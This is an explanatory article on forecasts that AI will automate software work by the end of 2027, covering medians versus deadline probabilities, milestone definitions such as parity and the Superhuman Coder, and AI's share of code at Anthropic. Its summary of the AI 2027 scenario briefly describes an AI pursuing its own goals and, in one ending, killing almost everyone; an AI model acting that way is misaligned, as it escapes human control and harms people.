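# Forecasts that AI will automate software work by the end of 2027, and how to evaluate them before the date

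## What does a forecast "by the end of 2027" claim?

Forecasts that AI will automate software work by the end of 2027 predict that AI systems will by then do the programming that people do now, at least inside the companies that build AI. They come from AI companies, from small research groups that study the pace of AI, and from executives whose firms employ programmers. Most rest on the rapid improvement of coding agents, which are AI models that take an instruction and then write, run and correct code on their own, sometimes for hours. Opinion about these agents has changed quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his own profession, as Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

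A dated forecast has an event, a deadline and a probability, and often a condition as well. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when the leading AI company will internally develop a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. It assumes no large catastrophes such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Each forecaster gave a median date and an 80% interval, with a 10% chance on either side, rather than a single probability for one deadline. Eli Lifland's median was 2030, with an interval from 2026 to beyond 2050, and Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, with an interval from 2026 to 2040.

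The condition that nobody slows AI development is easy to overlook, but it changes the claim. If governments halt AI development in March 2027, a forecast that assumed no slowdown lapses and does not count as wrong. Anyone using such a forecast to make plans also needs to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 40% chance if nobody slows AI down and a 4% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 4%, or 31%.

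### Who has made such forecasts, and why the date matters

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including computer science and engineering, and can work alone for days or weeks. OpenAI has named March 2028, just after the deadline, for automated AI research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the date an internal goal and said it might be quite wrong. The AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In November 2026 the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to take over a company's AI research would probably arrive during 2027, assuming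 no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed with Anthropic's date. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood in November 2025, he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. These people are not all forecasting the same event, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

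The date determines how long governments have to prepare. Anthropic attached its forecast to a list of requests, including government testing of AI models for national security risks and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, both of which take time to build. Companies' investments also depend on the date. Wiblin puts the AI industry's capital spending for 2026 at perhaps $600 billion, and reckons that the new data centres must bring in about that much revenue every year to give investors a good return, because the chips have a limited life. Programmers already feel some of the change. *We are all Product Engineers now* (Seldo, 2026) reports that the job market is badly damaged for junior programmers but growing for senior ones. A student who began a four-year computing degree this autumn will graduate in 2030, and would make different choices if the chance of automation by the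 end of 2027 were 5% rather than 60%.

### Probability by a date, median and most likely year

Forecasters summarise their views with three different figures, and readers often take one for another. Suppose someone spreads 100% over the years in which the event might happen:

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
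| 2027 | 25% | 30% |
| 2028 | 18% | 48% |
| 2029 | 12% | 60% |
| 2030 | 9% | 69% |
| Later | 31% | 100% |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, because no other year has a probability as high as 25%. The probability by the end of 2027 is 5% + 25% = 30%, so this forecaster thinks the event probably won't happen by then. The median, the date by which the probability reaches 50%, falls early in 2029. The forecaster can therefore say "2027 is the most likely year", "it probably won't happen by the end of 2027" and "my median is 2029" without contradiction.

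The peak and the median differ because the distribution is skewed. The event cannot happen in the past but can always be delayed further, so forecasts of this kind tend to have a peak fairly soon and a long tail of later dates. The tail makes the median later without moving the peak.

A reader also can't work out the probability by a deadline from the median alone. A second forecaster might give 5% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 60% to 2029 and 20% to later years. The median is again in 2029, but the probability by the end of 2027 is 5%, a sixth of the first forecaster's. A forecast therefore answers a question with a fixed deadline only if it gives the probability by that deadline.

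Real distributions look much like the table. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of reaching that level by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divides the distribution by presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, and the rest spread over later ones. Policymakers who planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely single term, would ignore almost two thirds of the distribution.

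Ord concludes that no single number sums up such a view. He writes that academics may hope readers will take a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. That is a good objection to naming a year, but it has much less force against a deadline probability, which only measures how much of the curve lies before one date.

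### The case of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario to be misread in this way. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onwards. Lifland, a co-author, summarised the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Through 2025 and 2026, AI gets better at coding and begins to speed up AI research. Early in 2027 it comes close to fully automating coding, and China steals OpenBrain's most advanced model. The AI then does more and more of the work of building its successors, and in about a year it goes from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that it is pursuing its own goals, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race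 continues and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and, with some luck, keeps control.

Many readers took the title as a prediction that all this would happen in 2027. On 22 November 2025, the authors added a note to the opening "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know when such AI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

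Scott Alexander, the co-author who wrote the final text, had already explained when it was published, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was at work. They kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which, taken literally, means about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly, far lower than the title suggests.

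The mix-up led to another when the AI Futures Project published new estimates around the turn of the year and several newspapers reported how far its date had slipped. The group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had compared its old mode with new medians or similar figures. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, but counting from 2027 overstates the delay by about a year. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

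### Words in place of numbers

Many forecasts give no probability. In June 2026 the chief executive of SAP, the German business-software company, suggested that AI could replace all of its human developers within a few years, according to Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI within a few years* (2026). Because he only said "could", we could not call him wrong if SAP still employed thousands of developers in 2030, or especially right if it employed none.

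The strength of Anthropic's forecast depends on which verb it uses. The public summary of its recommendations reads "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and, a page earlier, that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt took "we expect" to mean more than 50%, and "could" or the company's phrase "pretty well on track" to mean something lower, perhaps above 25%. He had to assume 50% to have a claim he could test.

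Other readers would have picked different numbers. In a survey of intelligence analysts in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, the most common reading of "could" was 50% and of "expect" 80%, but for each word only about six in ten analysts answered within ten percentage points of that figure. Expertise in the subject does not remove this disagreement. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less.

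People have long read different probabilities into the same phrase. In 1951 a CIA office judged a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year to be a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took that to mean about 65%, but his colleagues' interpretations ranged from 20% to 80%, as Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability*. US intelligence agencies now have a directive that assigns each phrase a range, so that "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, but Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore such guidelines.

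Scoring a forecast requires a numerical probability. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If the event has not happened by the deadline, a forecast that it "could" happen scores 0.06 if "could" is read as 25%, and 0.25 if it is read as 50%. "Expect", read as 80%, scores 0.64. A forecaster who used only these words can choose the reading with the best score afterwards. "On track" is even harder to score, because it describes the present pace and leaves open whether that pace will last.

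### Capability, release and adoption

A forecast with a number and a deadline may still leave open which of three dates it refers to. An AI company may have a system that can do all its coding months before it sells that system, and its customers may then take years to reorganise their work around it. Lifland and Jurkovic said explicitly that they meant the first date. They separately estimated the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones at 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. Greenblatt also read Anthropic's forecast as a claim about what exists, not about what is on sale, though he expected strong public evidence to follow soon.

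Adoption comes later than capability. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years, but expected it to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five. Fortune (2026) reported his reason, which was that the capability would take time to spread through society. Even in Alexander's summary of *AI 2027*, a deliberately fast story, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and most of the economy is automated only around 2029.

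Because the deadline is so close, whether a forecast of automation "by the end of 2027" comes true can depend on whether it refers to capability, release or adoption. Suppose a company builds AI that can automate software work. It finishes the system in October 2027, releases it in February 2028, and most software firms rely on it by 2030. The forecast is then true if it referred to capability, but false if it referred to release or adoption. The capability date is also the hardest for outsiders to check. On 1 January 2028 the system might already exist, but the public could not know until the company released it or let outsiders examine it.

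## Which outcomes would count as automating software work?

Two forecasters can agree on the deadline and that they are predicting a capability, but still have different events in mind. One may expect AI to write most of a company's code, while the other expects the company to be able to manage without its programmers. These events could happen years apart. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that if you expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple your median forecast.

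### Writing code and finishing tasks

The weakest outcome in common use is that AI writes most code, meaning that more than half of the new code a company accepts in some period came from an AI model. This can happen while its engineers still choose every detail and check every line, so we can't infer from it whether the company could do without them.

It is harder for AI to complete most of its assigned engineering tasks with no human help between the instruction and the finished work. Its success rate depends on which tasks people assign. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks in a month, gives AI the 300 that look most suitable, and accepts 200 of the results without changes. The AI has completed two thirds of its assigned tasks but only a fifth of the company's. The success rate may even fall if engineers give a better model harder work.

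Success at tasks can also overstate how much of a job AI can do. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval consists of realistic tasks from many occupations, and GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release. AI's economic effects nevertheless remained small. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* treats this as a failing of the benchmark, though slow adoption is probably part of the explanation too.

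### Parity

Cotra's milestones measure how much a whole field would lose without its people. Farming would still lose its entire harvest, because tractors can't run a farm by themselves. Giving up the machines would probably also cut the harvest by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

She uses "adequacy" for the first point at which AI alone could make any progress. "Parity" comes when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing all the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed up the work. This is already true in chess if the goal is to win as many games as possible per dollar.

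Greenblatt adopted parity for his own forecasts in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. By his definition, a field reaches parity when dismissing all its humans would harm the field less than going back to the AI of 2020, which predates coding agents. For AI research and development, "humans" means everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research.

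The invented figures below show how the thresholds relate. A company with both its staff and its current AI works at a speed of 100.

| Speed without the humans | Speed with the humans and only the AI of 2020 | Strongest outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | None |
| 3 | 30 | Adequacy |
| 20 | 15 | Parity |
| 80 | 10 | "Full automation" as Cotra earlier defined it (a slowdown of less than 25%) |
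| 95 | 5 | Full automation in Greenblatt's sense (a slowdown of about 5%) |
| 102 | 5 | Supremacy |

Parity is a weaker standard than it may sound. The company in the third row would lose four fifths of its speed if its people left, so it has a strong reason to keep them. Cotra expects humans to still be better than AI at many important parts of the work when a field first reaches parity.

### Automated Coder and Superhuman Coder

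The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is in effect parity for coding alone. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a more exact definition in its calculations, under which a present-day company that ran an Automated Coder on 5% of its computing power, with no human coders, would work as fast as it would with only human coders and no AI.

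The company would still have its researchers, who could keep choosing experiments and telling the AI what they wanted. Parity in AI research and development removes the researchers as well, so it is harder to reach. A reader of Greenblatt's post noticed that his chart gave the Automated Coder a higher probability than parity in every year, and asked whether the order should be reversed. The definition of Automated Coder only compares AI with engineers, and only for coding, although the name suggests complete automation.

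In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic specified how much faster and cheaper than the best engineer a Superhuman Coder must be. The leading AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The agents must, on average, finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They must also handle tasks from any researcher's speciality, but they need not come up with ideas for experiments or decide which ones matter.

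For a company with 500 research engineers, that means 15,000 agents. A job that takes the company's best engineer 30 working days would take each agent one day. The speedup is measured on the total time a task takes, so an agent that thinks 30 times as fast as a person but spends hours waiting for programs to run would not qualify.

The speed and cost conditions could decide whether the forecast comes true by the deadline. Lifland estimated that, at the 2024 pace of progress, it would take a median of 6.9 months to go from an AI that could do all this coding at human speed and cost to one that met the full definition, with an 80% interval of one month to four years. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave a median of 13.5 months. Even if AI shortened these gaps by speeding up research, an AI that matched every engineer in September 2027 might still not meet the full definition by the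 end of the year.

A company with a Superhuman Coder would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so it would also have an Automated Coder, but a company could have an Automated Coder without having a Superhuman Coder. The AI Futures Project made the Automated Coder its main coding milestone in December 2025, which partly loosened the efficiency requirement, so its newer forecast dates aren't directly comparable with those from April 2025.

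### Full automation and the Superhuman AI Researcher

Coding is only part of AI research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide the research into implementing experiments (including writing, running and monitoring code) and selecting them (including having ideas and interpreting results). They expected the first Superhuman Coders to work in large teams under elite human scientists.

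Under Greenblatt's definition of full automation, dismissing every human would slow the work by only about 5%, so those scientists would add almost nothing. In spring 2026 he estimated a probability of perhaps 26% that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028, a year after the deadline here, and 30% that AI would reach parity by then. Full automation is a far stricter condition than parity, but his estimate for it is only four percentage points lower. If full automation cannot come before parity, his estimates put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 87% if parity arrives by then.

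Cotra similarly guessed, in her post on Planned Obsolescence, that AI research would go from parity to supremacy within a year, because AI would then be doing the work of millions of researchers. If she is right, the choice between parity and full automation makes little difference over a decade, but it could easily determine whether a forecast with a fixed deadline comes true.

Changing the field of work has a larger effect on the forecast date. Greenblatt's median was early 2031 for parity in AI research, and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to maintain the AI industry and win wars, including mining and manufacturing.

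The Superhuman AI Researcher has had several definitions. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland required an AI that could do the job of the best human AI researcher, with the same multiples of 30 for speed and number of copies as the Superhuman Coder. In December the AI Futures Project dropped those multiples. It instead required an Automated Coder that, using 1% of the company's computing power, could also match the research taste (skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments) of a staff in which everyone was as skilled as the company's top researcher. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues described the milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

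In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use another standard for fully automated AI research. They imagine AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. The AI has to match the company's existing researchers but need not match the best one.

### Where the order is uncertain

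Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that, under their 2025 definitions, a Superhuman Coder cannot arrive after a Superhuman AI Researcher, because coding is part of AI research. They gave a 15% chance that both would arrive together, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI. Their median estimate of the gap was about four months.

Coding's lead may be even smaller than that. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which the model Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But all the tasks had answers that could be verified, which isn't true of much research.

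Other pairs of outcomes could happen in either order. AI research could reach parity before any AI was cheap and fast enough to be a Superhuman Coder, or a Superhuman Coder with poor judgement could come first. An AI might also outperform the world's best researchers working without AI while human colleagues still made it 20% faster. The company would then have a Superhuman AI Researcher under the November 2026 definition, but not full automation under Greenblatt's.

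People also disagree about how much work the terms cover. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one participant was surprised that another took a Superhuman AI Researcher to be better than humans at "basically everything except vision". A reply on behalf of the forecasters limited the scope to everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI research. Even under this narrower definition, two judges could easily disagree about whether an AI that failed at one rare but important task qualified.

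### Choices that no company will make

The definitions of parity and the Automated Coder, and the most recent definition of the Superhuman AI Researcher, all depend on a choice between people and AI that companies are unlikely to make, because they can keep both. Adequacy has a similar problem. Cotra notes that when AI first becomes barely able to do research alone, nobody will bother to hand research over to it, so it will be hard to tell that it has reached that point.

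There is still a good case for these definitions because they count the total value of AI labour. Suppose AI writes 99% of a company's code, but the company can't produce anything that works without engineers. Judged by share of code, the engineers look almost redundant. The comparison behind the Automated Coder correctly shows that they are still needed, because the company would clearly keep them. Actual layoffs are a poor substitute for this comparison, since a company may cut staff because sales have fallen, or might hire more engineers after reaching parity if AI had made each of them more valuable.

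It is hard to agree on whether a company would give up its engineers before its AI. An executive may sincerely believe that she would, but she has never tried it. Programmers misjudge even simpler things. The AI Futures Project cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which people systematically overestimated how much AI was speeding them up.

The answer also depends on how long the company has to adjust. The engineers would take unwritten knowledge with them if they left tomorrow, and they might be left with a lot of code that no human had read if the AI disappeared instead. Greenblatt allows a brief period of adaptation in his wider version of parity, which includes manufacturing. The short definition of the Automated Coder doesn't specify an adjustment period.

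Indirect evidence could narrow the disagreement. The AI Futures Project estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive partly from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median guess was that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x, and the group's full model gave 32x. The group also uses the leading AI company's revenue, but is less sure what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. In November, Lifland and colleagues added Anthropic's figures on the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation.

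A company could also run a small version of the comparison by giving similar projects to agents without engineers and to engineers with the tools of 2020, then having reviewers judge the results without knowing who produced them. In April 2026 Cotra thought that agents doing AI research alone would probably get stuck and stop making progress within weeks, so a trial of a few months would be informative. An outage of the company's AI would also show what it loses without AI, and a long staff holiday with the agents still running would partly show what it loses without people. Neither would reveal slow damage, such as code that becomes impossible to maintain after a year.

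Most of this evidence would be inside the companies. METR had extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it. A company and an evaluator can therefore disagree about whether AI has crossed a threshold even when they have the same data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

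### Coding and software engineering

Coding is turning a description of a program into a working program. A software engineer also decides what to build, works out what a vague request means, judges whether the result is good, and is responsible for it when it fails. An AI could do all the coding and still leave much of this other work to people.

AI does best when it can easily check its own work. Greenblatt explains that an agent can write tests and then keep changing its program until it passes them, so a mistake rarely ruins the project. In early 2026 he tried this on two software projects that would have taken people between 3 and 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and the agents then did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features.

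The code was poor, and the agents sometimes chose the wrong priorities or stopped before attempting serious improvements. Greenblatt thought 15 minutes of human advice a day could help them a lot, because many of their mistakes were obvious to someone who barely knew the project. He also found that AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. His experiments used models that are now several releases old, so they are better evidence of which skills lag than of how far they lag today.

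Vague requests are a separate difficulty, and Lifland and the FutureSearch forecasters expected them to be a bigger obstacle than the size of the codebase. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long AI would need, at the 2024 pace, to go from projects with clear instructions and ready-made tests to projects with no tests and only a vague description. Lifland's median was six months and Jurkovic's was three, while the FutureSearch forecasters gave 18. For the step from small codebases to ones with more than 500,000 lines, Lifland and Jurkovic each gave three months and FutureSearch gave 11.

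People may stay responsible for software even after AI can do the work. If a bank's payment system fails overnight, an AI might find and repair the fault, but regulators will still hold the bank responsible. Its managers may want an engineer to approve the next change for that reason alone.

A forecast about software engineering needs a broader outcome than the Superhuman Coder, because that definition leaves out deciding what to build. Parity and full automation can cover the whole occupation if the forecaster defines the field to include all of it. The forecaster must also specify where the work takes place, because the Automated Coder, the Superhuman Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher all concern companies that develop AI. An AI that could replace the engineers at Anthropic might still struggle with a bank's 30-year-old accounting system.

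The table lists the outcomes in approximate order of difficulty.

| Outcome | Who uses it | What observers would see | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most code | AI companies, in public statements | More than half of newly accepted code comes from AI | The company, from its own records |
| AI completes most assigned tasks unaided | Anthropic tracks a related measure, the automation level of its research tasks | Reviewers accept more than half of the results without human help along the way | The company, or evaluators who can sample the tasks |
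| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project, Greenblatt | Indirect signs, such as coding uplift of 20x or more, or agents outperforming engineers who have no AI | Company staff, or evaluators with access to internal data |
| Parity in AI research and development | Cotra, Greenblatt | Agents alone make faster progress than human teams with the AI of 2020 | Company staff, or evaluators allowed to run a trial |
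| Superhuman Coder | Lifland and Jurkovic | Agents finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer, and 5% of the company's computing power runs 30 agents per engineer | The company, or evaluators who can test the system and see its costs |
| Full automation | Greenblatt (5% slowdown); Cotra earlier used 25% | Research continues at almost full speed when people stop contributing | The company, if it tries working without people for long enough |
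| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues | AI alone does better research than the world's best researchers could without AI | Nobody directly, since no such human team exists; company staff and evaluators could estimate it |

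## Are the share of code written by AI and the number of programming jobs good tests?

Most of the evidence about automation stays inside AI companies, so the public debate relies on two figures available to outsiders, the share of code written by AI and the number of people working as programmers. The share of code has already been tried as a test, because Dario Amodei made a forecast about it for a date that has now passed.

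### Amodei's forecast of March 2025

In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", which meant between June and September 2025. He hedged his next forecast, saying that in twelve months, by March 2026, "we may be in a world" with AI "writing essentially all of the code".

He did not predict that programmers would be out of work by then. In the same answer he said that a programmer would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to other people's and judge whether the design was secure. While people still did these things, he expected AI to make them more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over these tasks too, but he gave no date.

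In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and complained that people thought his forecast was wrong because the company had not fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this held "on many teams", but not uniformly. Journalists mostly reported his first statement to Benioff and missed the correction.

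That month, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, examined the claim and concluded that the forecast had probably failed. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared codebases. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. He relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, which outsiders can't check.

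Greenblatt also tried to quantify Amodei's error. He took "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half months and roughly a 65% chance by six months. On that reading, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. In October, Greenblatt himself estimated that AI would reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after the forecast, or between December 2025 and June 2026.

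### From "100%" in January to "over 90%" in September

In January 2026 several engineers made stronger claims, which Nolan (2026) collected in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote that AI had produced all of his code for more than two months and that the figure for the whole company was "pretty much 100%". An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" also said he no longer wrote code. But an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%, and the figure for Claude Code's own code at about 90%. Cherny may well be right about his own work, but his company-wide figure was too high unless he was counting something different.

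In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In October, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*).

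If both figures measure roughly the same thing, AI's share of code at Anthropic reached 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke, three to four times the midpoint of his range. Greenblatt's estimate may also have been slightly early. Amodei was right that AI's share would rise, but his forecast had a deadline, so it was mostly about speed, which he badly overestimated.

The figures for other companies are lower, and most of them are older. Nolan cites Microsoft's chief executive, who said in April 2025 that AI generated about 30% of the company's code, and a similar figure from Salesforce. She also cites a January 2026 study in the journal *Science* that examined functions in the programming language Python on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AI had written about 29% of the functions from the United States and a smaller share of those from elsewhere. Journals take months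 to publish studies, so the code was older than the article.

In a later analysis of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. A project counts even if people still write most of its code. Cherny expected most of the industry to catch up with Anthropic "in the coming months", but none of these figures is close to 90%.

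### One forecast, several verdicts

Whether Amodei was right depends on what is counted, which he did not specify. The table applies four readings to the later end of his range.

| Whose code | What counts | Evidence | Verdict for September 2025 | When AI reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority of Anthropic's teams | Merged lines | About 90% in October 2025 | Roughly true | Around autumn 2025 |
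| All of Anthropic | Merged lines | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | False | Probably between May and September 2026 |
| All of Anthropic | All useful code, including scripts that someone runs once | Closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 | Unclear | Possibly by autumn 2025 |
| Programmers everywhere | Code at other firms and on GitHub | About 30% in the figures above | False | Not yet, on those figures |

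Greenblatt called it charitable to apply the forecast to Anthropic alone. Amodei had spoken of "the code" without naming a company, and most listeners probably took him to mean programming in general.

Counting throwaway scripts can greatly change AI's share of code, because AI makes them so easy to produce. Suppose a company merges 10,000 lines in a week, 5,000 of them written by AI, and its engineers also have AI write 40,000 lines of scripts that they run once and delete. AI's share is 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code. Both figures are correct, but someone who hears only "90%" will probably assume it refers to merged code.

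AI's share of code also depends on the unit used to measure it. Engineers usually merge code in bundles called pull requests, which can be any size. If AI submits nine pull requests of 20 lines each and a person submits one of 1,000 lines, AI has written 90% of the pull requests but about 15% of the lines. Cherny described his output in pull requests, 22 on one day and 27 the day before.

Montoro points out that Anthropic's prospectus does not define "contribution" in the company's newest figure, so it could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes. Anthropic also did not disclose how much of Claude's code reaches the finished product without human corrections, and it warned investors that no third party had verified several of its operating figures.

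Anthropic's prospectus also reports that its engineers each contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which makes the 90% harder to interpret. Engineers wrote nearly all their code by hand in 2024, so if AI wrote exactly 90% of the 2026 code, each engineer was still writing over four times as much by hand as before (10% of 45 is 4.5). That hardly fits with Anthropic's description of engineers who increasingly direct and review Claude's work. If they were writing no more by hand than in 2024, AI's share of the lines would be about 98%. So either the true share is well above 90%, or a "contribution" is not a measure of the amount of code.

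### Why 90% of the code is not a tenfold speed-up

Engineers do more than write code, and some code is more useful than other code. So if people write only a tenth of the code, each of them is not necessarily ten times as productive.

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. She spends the other 28 deciding what to build, talking to colleagues, reviewing their code, running tests and debugging. AI now writes 90% of her code, and we generously assume this takes none of her time. She needs 1.2 hours to write the rest. The work that used to fill her week now takes 29.2 hours, so she is about 1.4 times as fast. If she also spends three hours checking the AI's code, she is only about 1.2 times as fast.

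If a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, the other 28 hours would remain even if AI wrote every line and nobody checked it, so she could never be more than 1.43 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get. To become ten times as fast, she would have to do the whole week's work in four hours, so AI would also have to save at least 24 of the 28 hours she doesn't spend writing code.

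Greenblatt guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as fast if AI wrote 90% of code, mainly because AI lets people produce a lot of code of very little value. A reader objected that good companies don't merge bad code, and said a speed-up of less than four times would be surprising. But the speed-up could be small even without a fall in code quality, if writing code was never most of an engineer's job.

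The reader's figure is less surprising for newer agents, which also run tests and trace bugs. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. For the engineer in the example to be four times as fast, AI would have to save at least 18 of her other 28 hours. AI could write 90% of her code whether she was 1.4 times or four times as fast, so that share isn't a good measure of how much AI speeds up her work.

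AI can also raise its share of the code by doing work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, and Anthropic cites it as an example of work that would not have happened without AI. The fixes are valuable, but they raised AI's share without replacing work that engineers were doing.

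Compilers are a more extreme case. These programs translate languages that people find easier to read into machine code, the long strings of simple numerical instructions that computers run. Early programmers wrote machine code by hand. Compilers now produce almost all of it, yet the number of programmers has risen enormously. Unlike compilers, coding agents also make decisions that the programmer left open, but the share of code they write doesn't measure how many of those decisions they make.

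A figure from Anthropic comes closer to a good test. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). That covers research as well as programming, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of code. Still, Anthropic could report either 26% or over 90% that month, depending on whether it measured who led the work or who wrote the code.

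### Programming jobs in 2026

Employment seems a more natural test, since a technology that automates a job should leave fewer people doing it. Figures from 2026 quantify the split between junior and senior programmers that Seldo described. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that US software job listings have risen 15% while employment among young developers has fallen 20%, with senior and AI-related positions leading the recovery. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that over four years, advertisements for beginner developers fell 27% and the pay of senior developers jumped, according to figures from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the charity Girls Who Code.

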